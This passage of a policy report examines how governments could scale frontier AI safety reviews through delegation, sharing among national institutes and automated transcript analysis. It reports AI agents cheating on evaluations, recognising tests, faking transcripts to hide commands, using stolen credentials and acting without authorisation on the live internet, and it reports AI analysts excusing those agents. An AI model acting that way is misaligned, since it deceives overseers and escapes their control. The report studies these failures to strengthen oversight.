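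If developers paid for a self-regulatory body, as brokers pay for FINRA, it could offer salaries above the federal limit that applies to the US centre. It might then attract people who would otherwise work for a developer, enlarging the pool of reviewers. But its supervisor would still need experts to judge whether its findings were sound.

### Testing delegation before relying on it

A regulator could try delegation on a small scale, as the FAA did when it returned Boeing's authority. Taking turns at inspection, as the FAA and Boeing did, would work less well in AI. Two 737s of the same type are nearly identical, so if findings differ, the inspectors are probably the reason. Successive AI models may differ a great deal, so the models themselves could also explain different findings. It would be better for a developer's unit and an outside team to test the same model without seeing each other's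 results.

Twenty such comparisons, each a standard review, would take 9,600 hours of outside reviewers' time, or 6% of the middle estimate of the pool's hours. The regulator could then delegate only the kinds of finding on which the two teams regularly agreed. Two teams can also agree because both missed the same thing, so agreement would be more convincing if some of the tests contained a known fault, such as a broken tool that made the model look harmless.

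## Sharing review work among national institutes

A government can divide reviews with other governments as well as delegate them to private designees. If five national institutes were each going to review the same model, doing 60% of the work once for all of them would cut their total work almost in half. Little of that saving is available today, because few institutes besides the British and American ones get to test unreleased models in depth.

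### Five forms of sharing and what they save

The table starts with the form of sharing that commits institutes to the least. H is the number of hours one institute would spend doing the whole review alone. The share of the work that institutes do only once is an assumption in every row.

| Form of sharing | What the institutes do | Share done once (assumed) | Total for five institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
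| Common methods | Run their own tests with the same software, settings and report format | 10% | 4.6H |
| Exchanged results | Run their own tests but skip some that a partner has already run | 30% | 3.8H |
| Joint tests | Plan one set of tests, split the runs and discuss the findings | 60% | 2.6H |
| Divided specialisms | Leave biology to one institute and cyber to another, and mostly rely on them | 80% | 1.8H |
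| Formal mutual recognition | Accept a partner's finding under an agreement and check only local questions | 95% | 1.2H |

Without sharing, n institutes spend nH hours in total. If they can do a share s of the work once for everyone, each still has to do the remaining 1 − s itself:

**total hours = H × (s + n × (1 − s))**

With five institutes and s = 0.6, the total falls from 5H to 2.6H, or from 2,400 hours to 1,248 for a standard 480-hour review.

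The formula assumes that, without sharing, all five institutes would do the full review. If only two would, joint testing saves 288 hours, cutting the total from 960 to 672. Coordination would cancel that saving if it took each institute more than 144 hours.

If only one institute would have done the review, there is no duplication to remove, and adding four partners raises total reviewer time from 480 hours to 1,248. The partners get a finding they can rely on in much less time than a full review would take them. The first institute gains only if its partners take over some of its work. If all five split the shared part equally, its own hours fall to about 250.

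Sharing would save more if governments wanted more reviews. If the UK and US institutes each wanted findings on all four of the EU Code's risks for the 18 releases counted in the year to June 2026, the two would together need 72,000 review hours a year under the middle estimate.

| How the two institutes work | Hours a year | Share of their hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 69,120 | 96% |
| Joint tests, with 60% done once | 48,384 | 67% |
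| Each fully accepts the other's findings | 34,560 | 48% |

### The international network

The main forum for sharing review work is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024), and built on a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul six months earlier.

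In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the network's changing priorities. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

Since then the network has mostly published guidance on common methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes some principles that the network's members agreed on in February 2026. For example, evaluators should state what an evaluation is for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and include estimates of uncertainty. The members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on what evaluators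 should share or keep secret.

The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting a model to show its full ability, and finding faults in a test. The next guidance will focus on AI agents.

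Sharing software is the least demanding form of sharing, but it can still save small teams time. The clearest example is the British institute's Inspect software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A new institute that adopts Inspect can start work without first writing its own software.

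### Three joint testing exercises

The network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. All three were meant to improve testing methods rather than decide whether a model was safe.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
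| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led, with other members contributing | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking (Mistral Large only) |
| July 2025 | All members except the US | Four models used as agents, two for each subject | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

#### The first exercise

In the first exercise, all three institutes ran the same test of school mathematics problems. Each gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, but the model's scores differed by more than five percentage points between institutes, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

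Staff at the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference in their scores to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately prepared the model in different ways. The American team had it reason before answering and worked on improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the UK's. A country that accepted only the British result would have underestimated what the model could do by more than nine points. Before institutes can rely on one another's results, they have to agree on how much effort to put into getting the best performance from the model.

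#### The second exercise

Singapore ran the language tests in the second exercise, and its partners supplied native speakers. Together they translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

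An AI model graded the answers first, and its grades were fairly similar across languages. Native speakers then found mistakes in the grading, especially in Telugu and Farsi. Checking by native speakers is well suited to sharing among institutes, since neither the British nor the American institute is likely to employ a Telugu-speaking safety tester.

Most of the results came from a single run, so small differences between languages are unreliable. Singapore had repeated some tests in English and Japanese beforehand and found the results consistent enough. Japan and Australia also ran tests in Japanese and Mandarin to check whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

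For the hacking tests, France contributed its own benchmark and the UK ran about 130,000 samples from it. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members saved time later by agreeing on their prompts before they started. The paper also warns against treating the results as a sign that any model is safe to release.

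#### The third exercise

The third exercise tested AI agents, and this testing proved much harder to share. Besides translating the task, translators had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate. If they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, making the agent look less capable than it was.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other in about 23%. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient.

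Canada's reviewers noticed that the agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi because they failed to use the tools properly, not because they had detected the danger. An English-only test would not have shown this. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, each varying different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes, so partners could avoid paying for the larger limit when they tested similar models.

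Faults in the test environment made the scores less reliable. On one of the two hacking benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist. Any institute that reused the task without checking it would have repeated the mistake.

Joint exercises also take a lot of people. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors. If each gave one 40-hour week, the exercise would have taken 2,800 hours, almost as much as six standard reviews. Some of that was one-time work on translations and methods, but partners would still have to coordinate far less to test new models every few weeks.

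### Joint tests by the UK and the US

The British and American institutes came closest to sharing real reviews in late 2024, when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a joint report on each. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude report also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared findings.

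In 2025 the American and British institutes divided some of the work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by subject. The American team looked for security flaws, while the British team tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse. Neither had to repeat the other's work, and OpenAI could fix both kinds of problem.

The two institutes have continued to work together since the US centre was renamed, but it is unclear how closely. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* named the centre as a partner in its testing and research. The British AI minister said the same month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The article also reported that the institute was working with the US government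 and developers.

Neither statement mentions a joint report on a single model like the two from 2024. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give both institutes their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The institutes may therefore be testing the same models separately.

The UK institute's role in the partnership also depends on American goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It had only eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, so a similar delay could use up the whole period before a release.

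### What other industries accept from one another

#### Security products

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory tests the product against written requirements, and a national body checks the work and issues the certificate. The manufacturer can then use the certificate in the other countries without paying for a second evaluation.

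Since 2014, recognition has generally covered only products certified at the lowest two of seven assurance levels or tested against requirements that members wrote together. Governments can also refuse to recognize a certificate on national security grounds. Some European countries have recognized one another's certificates at higher levels, which suggests that a small group with similar skills can recognize more of one another's work than a large group can.

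Some members accept certificates but do not issue any. Those that issue them must let other members inspect their work. An AI network could divide its members the same way. Kenya, for example, could then rely on a British finding before it had the staff to produce its own.

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so AI institutes that copied the system would have to issue and check findings much faster than is usual under Common Criteria.

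#### Cancer drugs

Project Orbis lets several countries review a new cancer drug at about the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration started it in 2019 with Australia and Canada, and regulators from Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK joined later. The regulators exchange assessments and discuss difficult questions.

The drug company applies separately in each country, and each regulator makes its own decision rather than recognising another's approval. Two regulators can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

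This is probably the best approach for AI institutes at present. Most of them do not approve models, so they have no approvals to recognise, but they can exchange evidence. The UK institute says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. The EU could go further, because its Code already calls for outside tests. If the AI Office agreed to count a British biology test towards that requirement, the developer would not need a second one.

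#### Aircraft

Under an agreement between the US and the EU, the aviation authority in the manufacturer's territory does most of the work of certifying a new aircraft. The other authority validates the result, concentrating on new features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. For some parts and minor changes, it accepts the original approval without further technical review.

Each authority keeps the right to investigate and to ground an aircraft. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the European agency did its own review of the changes to the aircraft and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Partners in an AI agreement would need a similar right to reopen a finding after an incident, and enough expert staff to use it.

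### Obstacles to sharing

#### Secrets and consent

Institutes cannot freely pass classified findings to partners. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US have long shared intelligence, but the network's other six members are not part of that arrangement. Findings about weapons and hacking are therefore among the hardest to share, even though specialists in those fields are scarce.

Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, but it means partners who read a result cannot repeat the test.

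Developers also have to agree to institutes sharing review work. They often give the US centre versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). A company that accepts the risk of doing this with one institute may not accept it with ten. Microsoft plans to share testing priorities and methods through the network, which is easier to agree to than sharing results from an unreleased model.

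Developers could let institutes share test results without sharing access to the model. One institute would test the model, and a standard clause in its agreement with the developer would let it send the findings to named partners. The partners would have to rely more on the first institute's work, but fewer people would have access to the model.

#### Unequal skills and national interests

An institute should not accept a result unless it has some way to judge the team that produced it. Only three of the nine participants ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, and the first exercise showed that even experienced teams can differ. Institutes could regularly test the same public model and compare scores before relying on one another's work on private models. This would take reviewers' time but would also train the less experienced teams.

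The members also have different aims. One reason the US centre takes part is to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Most leading developers are American, so the US has less to gain from its partners' findings than they have from US findings. The US can also limit its partners' access, as it did in September.

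A country that wants to build its own AI assurance industry also has a commercial reason not to accept foreign tests. The British government thinks its industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British firms win some of that work, and argue that some uses in critical infrastructure will need domestic evaluators. But they think the UK could be an honest broker, because its institute does not belong to either AI superpower.

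#### One mistake in every country

If every country relies on one review, a mistake in it affects all of them, as happened with the 737 MAX. In the first joint exercise, by contrast, the institutes found the fault in their mathematics scores because three teams had run the same test. If the others had accepted Singapore's 89.9%, they would have had no reason to look for a fault.

Summaries can spread mistakes too. Seah and colleagues found in their detailed analysis that one of the hacking models, Model E, performed worse when its answers were more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and the AI Security Institute's summary repeats the error. The mix-up matters little in a study of methods, but a similar one in a safety review could lead a government to restrict the wrong model.

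Partners can reduce this risk by repeating a few tests. Suppose one of ten tests contains a mistake that anyone repeating it would notice, and four partners each repeat one test. If they choose at random, they have a 34% chance of catching the mistake. If they agree to repeat different tests, the chance rises to 40%. They should also use different software for some of the repeats, because a fault in a shared program could give every team the same wrong answer.

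## Tools and AI assistants that let each reviewer cover more

Software can do part of a review, but the gain is limited by the work people still have to do. If software did 80% of the work without taking up any human time, each reviewer could cover five times as much. No published measurement seems to show a gain that large for a whole review. In one large trial, an AI auditor missed about two-fifths of the faults it was looking for, even with its best tool.

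Shared testing software runs tests, AI systems read the records of those tests, and AI agents design and run their own tests.

### Shared testing software

In April 2024, the UK institute AISI published Inspect, software that handles the routine parts of a test. It sends tasks to the model, lets the model use tools over many steps, records what happens and can have another model grade the answers. The institute has since released dozens of ready-made tests and parts of its own research software. It has also released optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. This mainly saves computing rather than people's time, but it helps a team that has to share a rate-limited interface.

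No one seems to have published a figure for the hours Inspect saves. Most of the saving is probably in building tests, which the 480-hour working value for a standard review excludes. Inspect could therefore save a new evaluator months of work but barely shorten an experienced team's next review. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues say in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators still put significant engineering work into setting up and maintaining their systems.

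### AI systems that read transcripts

A transcript is the record of what an AI agent wrote and did during a test. In AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, agents based on nine models produced 6,390 transcripts while attempting 71 hacking tasks, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. They showed problems that could not be seen in the scores. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%, so those failures were not evidence that the agents lacked hacking skills.

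With Inspect Scout, the institute's tool for this work, a reviewer writes a "scanner" to look for one feature, such as a refusal or a sign that the model has detected that it is being tested, and runs it on thousands of transcripts at once. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises reviewers to compare a sample of the results with human judgements before relying on them.

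Transect, which the institute released in October 2026, uses Scout to turn one very long run into a timeline:

1. The reviewer describes the test and defines categories of activity, with help from subject experts if necessary.
2. The software extracts recorded facts, such as when the agent delegated work to other agents.
3. A language model puts each of the agent's outputs into a category.
4. The reviewer reads the timeline and follows any label back to the passage behind it.

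In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used a model to label the 580 outputs of an agent whose research project had generated almost 13 million tokens. The model labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. The labels were fairly consistent, but a model can make the same mistake five times, and Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with experts' labels. They also did not measure how much time Transect saved.

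In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

In a separate experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. The result is encouraging for detecting complicated misbehaviour, but a model may not need written reasoning for simple misbehaviour.

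#### Is there a measured time saving?

*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) reports that Docent, Transluce's own tool for reading transcripts, took less than an hour to find why a newer OpenAI coding model scored lower than its predecessor. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and it did better on tasks where neither ran out. Transluce did not time a person doing the same job.

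People can misjudge how much time AI tools save them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025 and the programmers were not reviewing models, so the figure may not apply to reviewers today.

The larger benefit may be that people can examine records they would otherwise never read. The transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation were about as long as 10,000 novels (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans can't fight AI with AI*). Assuming a novel takes five hours to read, reading the transcripts would take 50,000 hours, a third of what the whole pool of reviewers can supply in a year. The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

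### AI agents that design and run tests

An auditing agent questions a model, uses the answers to choose what to try next, and reports possible problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent on 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to disclose it when asked. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

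The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. With that tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool hardly helped with models that had learned it from example conversations and were then trained more strongly not to confess. A stronger agent might do better on both kinds of model.

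AI auditors also raise false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for a hidden quirk in a model without knowing what the quirk might be. When the model was unmodified and had no planted quirk, the auditor correctly found none in only 49% or 53% of cases, depending on the model's instructions. It often reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could apply to almost any model.

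Suppose ten of 100 models have a serious fault, and an auditor finds 58% of faults but raises a false alarm on half of the sound models. It would flag about 51 models, and people would have to sort through them all to find the six or so that were faulty. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different auditors and different tests.

### How much automation can save

If a share *p* of the work runs *k* times faster, the total gain is:

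**gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)**

Here *k* is based on human time, including time spent checking the software's output. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, *k* is 10, however fast the software runs. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Share automated | k = 2 | k = 10 | No human time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
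| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A deep review by six people over 17 weeks takes 4,080 person-hours. If software does 80% of the work without human help, people still have to do 816 hours. If checking the software's work takes a tenth of the hours it saved, that adds 326 hours, for a total of about 1,140.

Checking an AI assistant's work could take a reviewer a long time. According to Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), coding agents that analyse data can misread it or pick unrepresentative examples, and these mistakes do not show in the final output. Finding them means reading hundreds of lines of logs. Transluce built a tool that displays each step of an analysis to make it easier to check.

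Even with a fivefold gain, weekly deep reviews of five developers would need 212,160 hours a year, more than the pool's 152,160. Monthly deep reviews would need 48,960 hours, which the pool could cover.

The gain also depends on whose hours the software saves. In a standard review of harmful manipulation, the lead spends 160 hours and her colleagues spend 320. If software replaced only the colleagues, each review would take a third as many human hours, but the pool could still complete only 44 reviews a year because it has so few leads.

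### What stays with people

An automated auditor can run far more scenarios than a person can, but whoever writes the scenarios influences what it finds. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their agent results from Petri, an automated auditor that had run 106 preset scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With those results, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

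People also have to judge ambiguous behaviour, such as whether a model has cheated. In one hacking test, CAISI, the US centre at NIST, had forbidden models to look up any additional information about the software flaw. Staff later decided that downloading the target's source code was fair, because human security researchers often do the same, and rewrote the rule. CAISI's AI reviewers could then apply the new rule, and clearer rules of this kind reduced their false alarms.

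The Transect trial left a similar question open. The labelling model classed only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the model may have missed some because it gave each output a single label. An expert would have to read the outputs to find out.

Interviews are hard to automate because reviewers use them to learn what isn't in the records, and an employee is probably more likely to volunteer an awkward fact to a person she trusts than to a program. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of AI incidents to be able to interview the developer's staff as well as see complete transcripts.

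A named person has to answer for the conclusion. If a developer or regulator disputes a finding, that person must be able to explain the evidence and accept responsibility for a mistake.

### Do similar models share blind spots?

An AI assistant that resembles the model under review may overlook the same problems or excuse the same conduct. In the Transect trial, the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the research and labelled it, though the trial was meant to demonstrate the tool, not to judge whether the model was safe.

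The most worrying example is the Hugging Face investigation, in which the investigators' AI analysts sometimes sided with the agents they were studying. One analyst did not clearly label an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Albergotti reports that a second then suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the unauthorised message board where the agents had planned the attack.

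Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the AI analysts' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. None of this proves that similarity was the cause. The analysts may have adopted the attackers' point of view after reading so much of their writing, in which case another developer's model could have made the same mistake.

#### Using several models

One remedy is to use models from different developers. CAISI has three models read each transcript and combines their scores. It found that this reduced the effect of any one model's occasional errors.

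How much it helps to use several models depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three models each miss a fifth of the cheating and their errors are unrelated, less than 1% of it will be missed by all three. If they all miss the same cases, using three is no better than using one. CAISI bases its support for the method on practical experience, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of shared errors.

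#### Human spot checks

People catch mistakes that AI judges make. In the international network's third joint exercise, human reviewers disagreed with the AI judges in about a quarter of cases. The Hugging Face investigators checked their most important claims by hand.

A person who reads a random sample of transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour, and so can a regulator that repeats a few findings chosen at random. While developing its transcript review system, CAISI therefore made its AI reviewers flag too much and had people discard the false alarms. The system identifies suspicious messages by number, so nobody has to search the whole transcript.

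#### Known planted faults

Planting faults gives the best evidence of the three methods, because the testers know the right answer and can calculate an error rate. AuditBench did this for 14 behaviours. An evaluator could do the same before each major review by mixing a few doctored models or transcripts with the real ones and counting how many its tools detect.

The result is a fair guide to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. The AuditBench rates varied widely with the training method used to plant the faults, and nobody knows which method produces faults most like accidental ones.

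### When models make checking harder

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are also getting better at recognising tests. Evaluators then have to work out how a model that recognises a test would behave outside one.

Some agents also tamper with the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to make the transcript show one command while they ran a different one. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators learned of the trick only on their third visit. Until then, even a careful person or model who trusted the transcripts could have been fooled.

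A single incident can create a lot of extra checking. After agents took unauthorised action on the live internet during a UK test in July 2026, the UK's AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on security. It couldn't resume most evaluations until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

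Suppose checks for cheating and tampering take reviewers a tenth of a review's original hours. If 80% of the original work were automated and required no other human time, each reviewer could cover 3.3 times as much work instead of five times as much, and the deep review would take 1,224 human hours instead of 816.

Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help people do it. The Hugging Face agents at least reasoned in ordinary language, and the investigators had no strong reason to suspect their own AI analysts of sabotage. He doesn't think investigators of future incidents can count on either.
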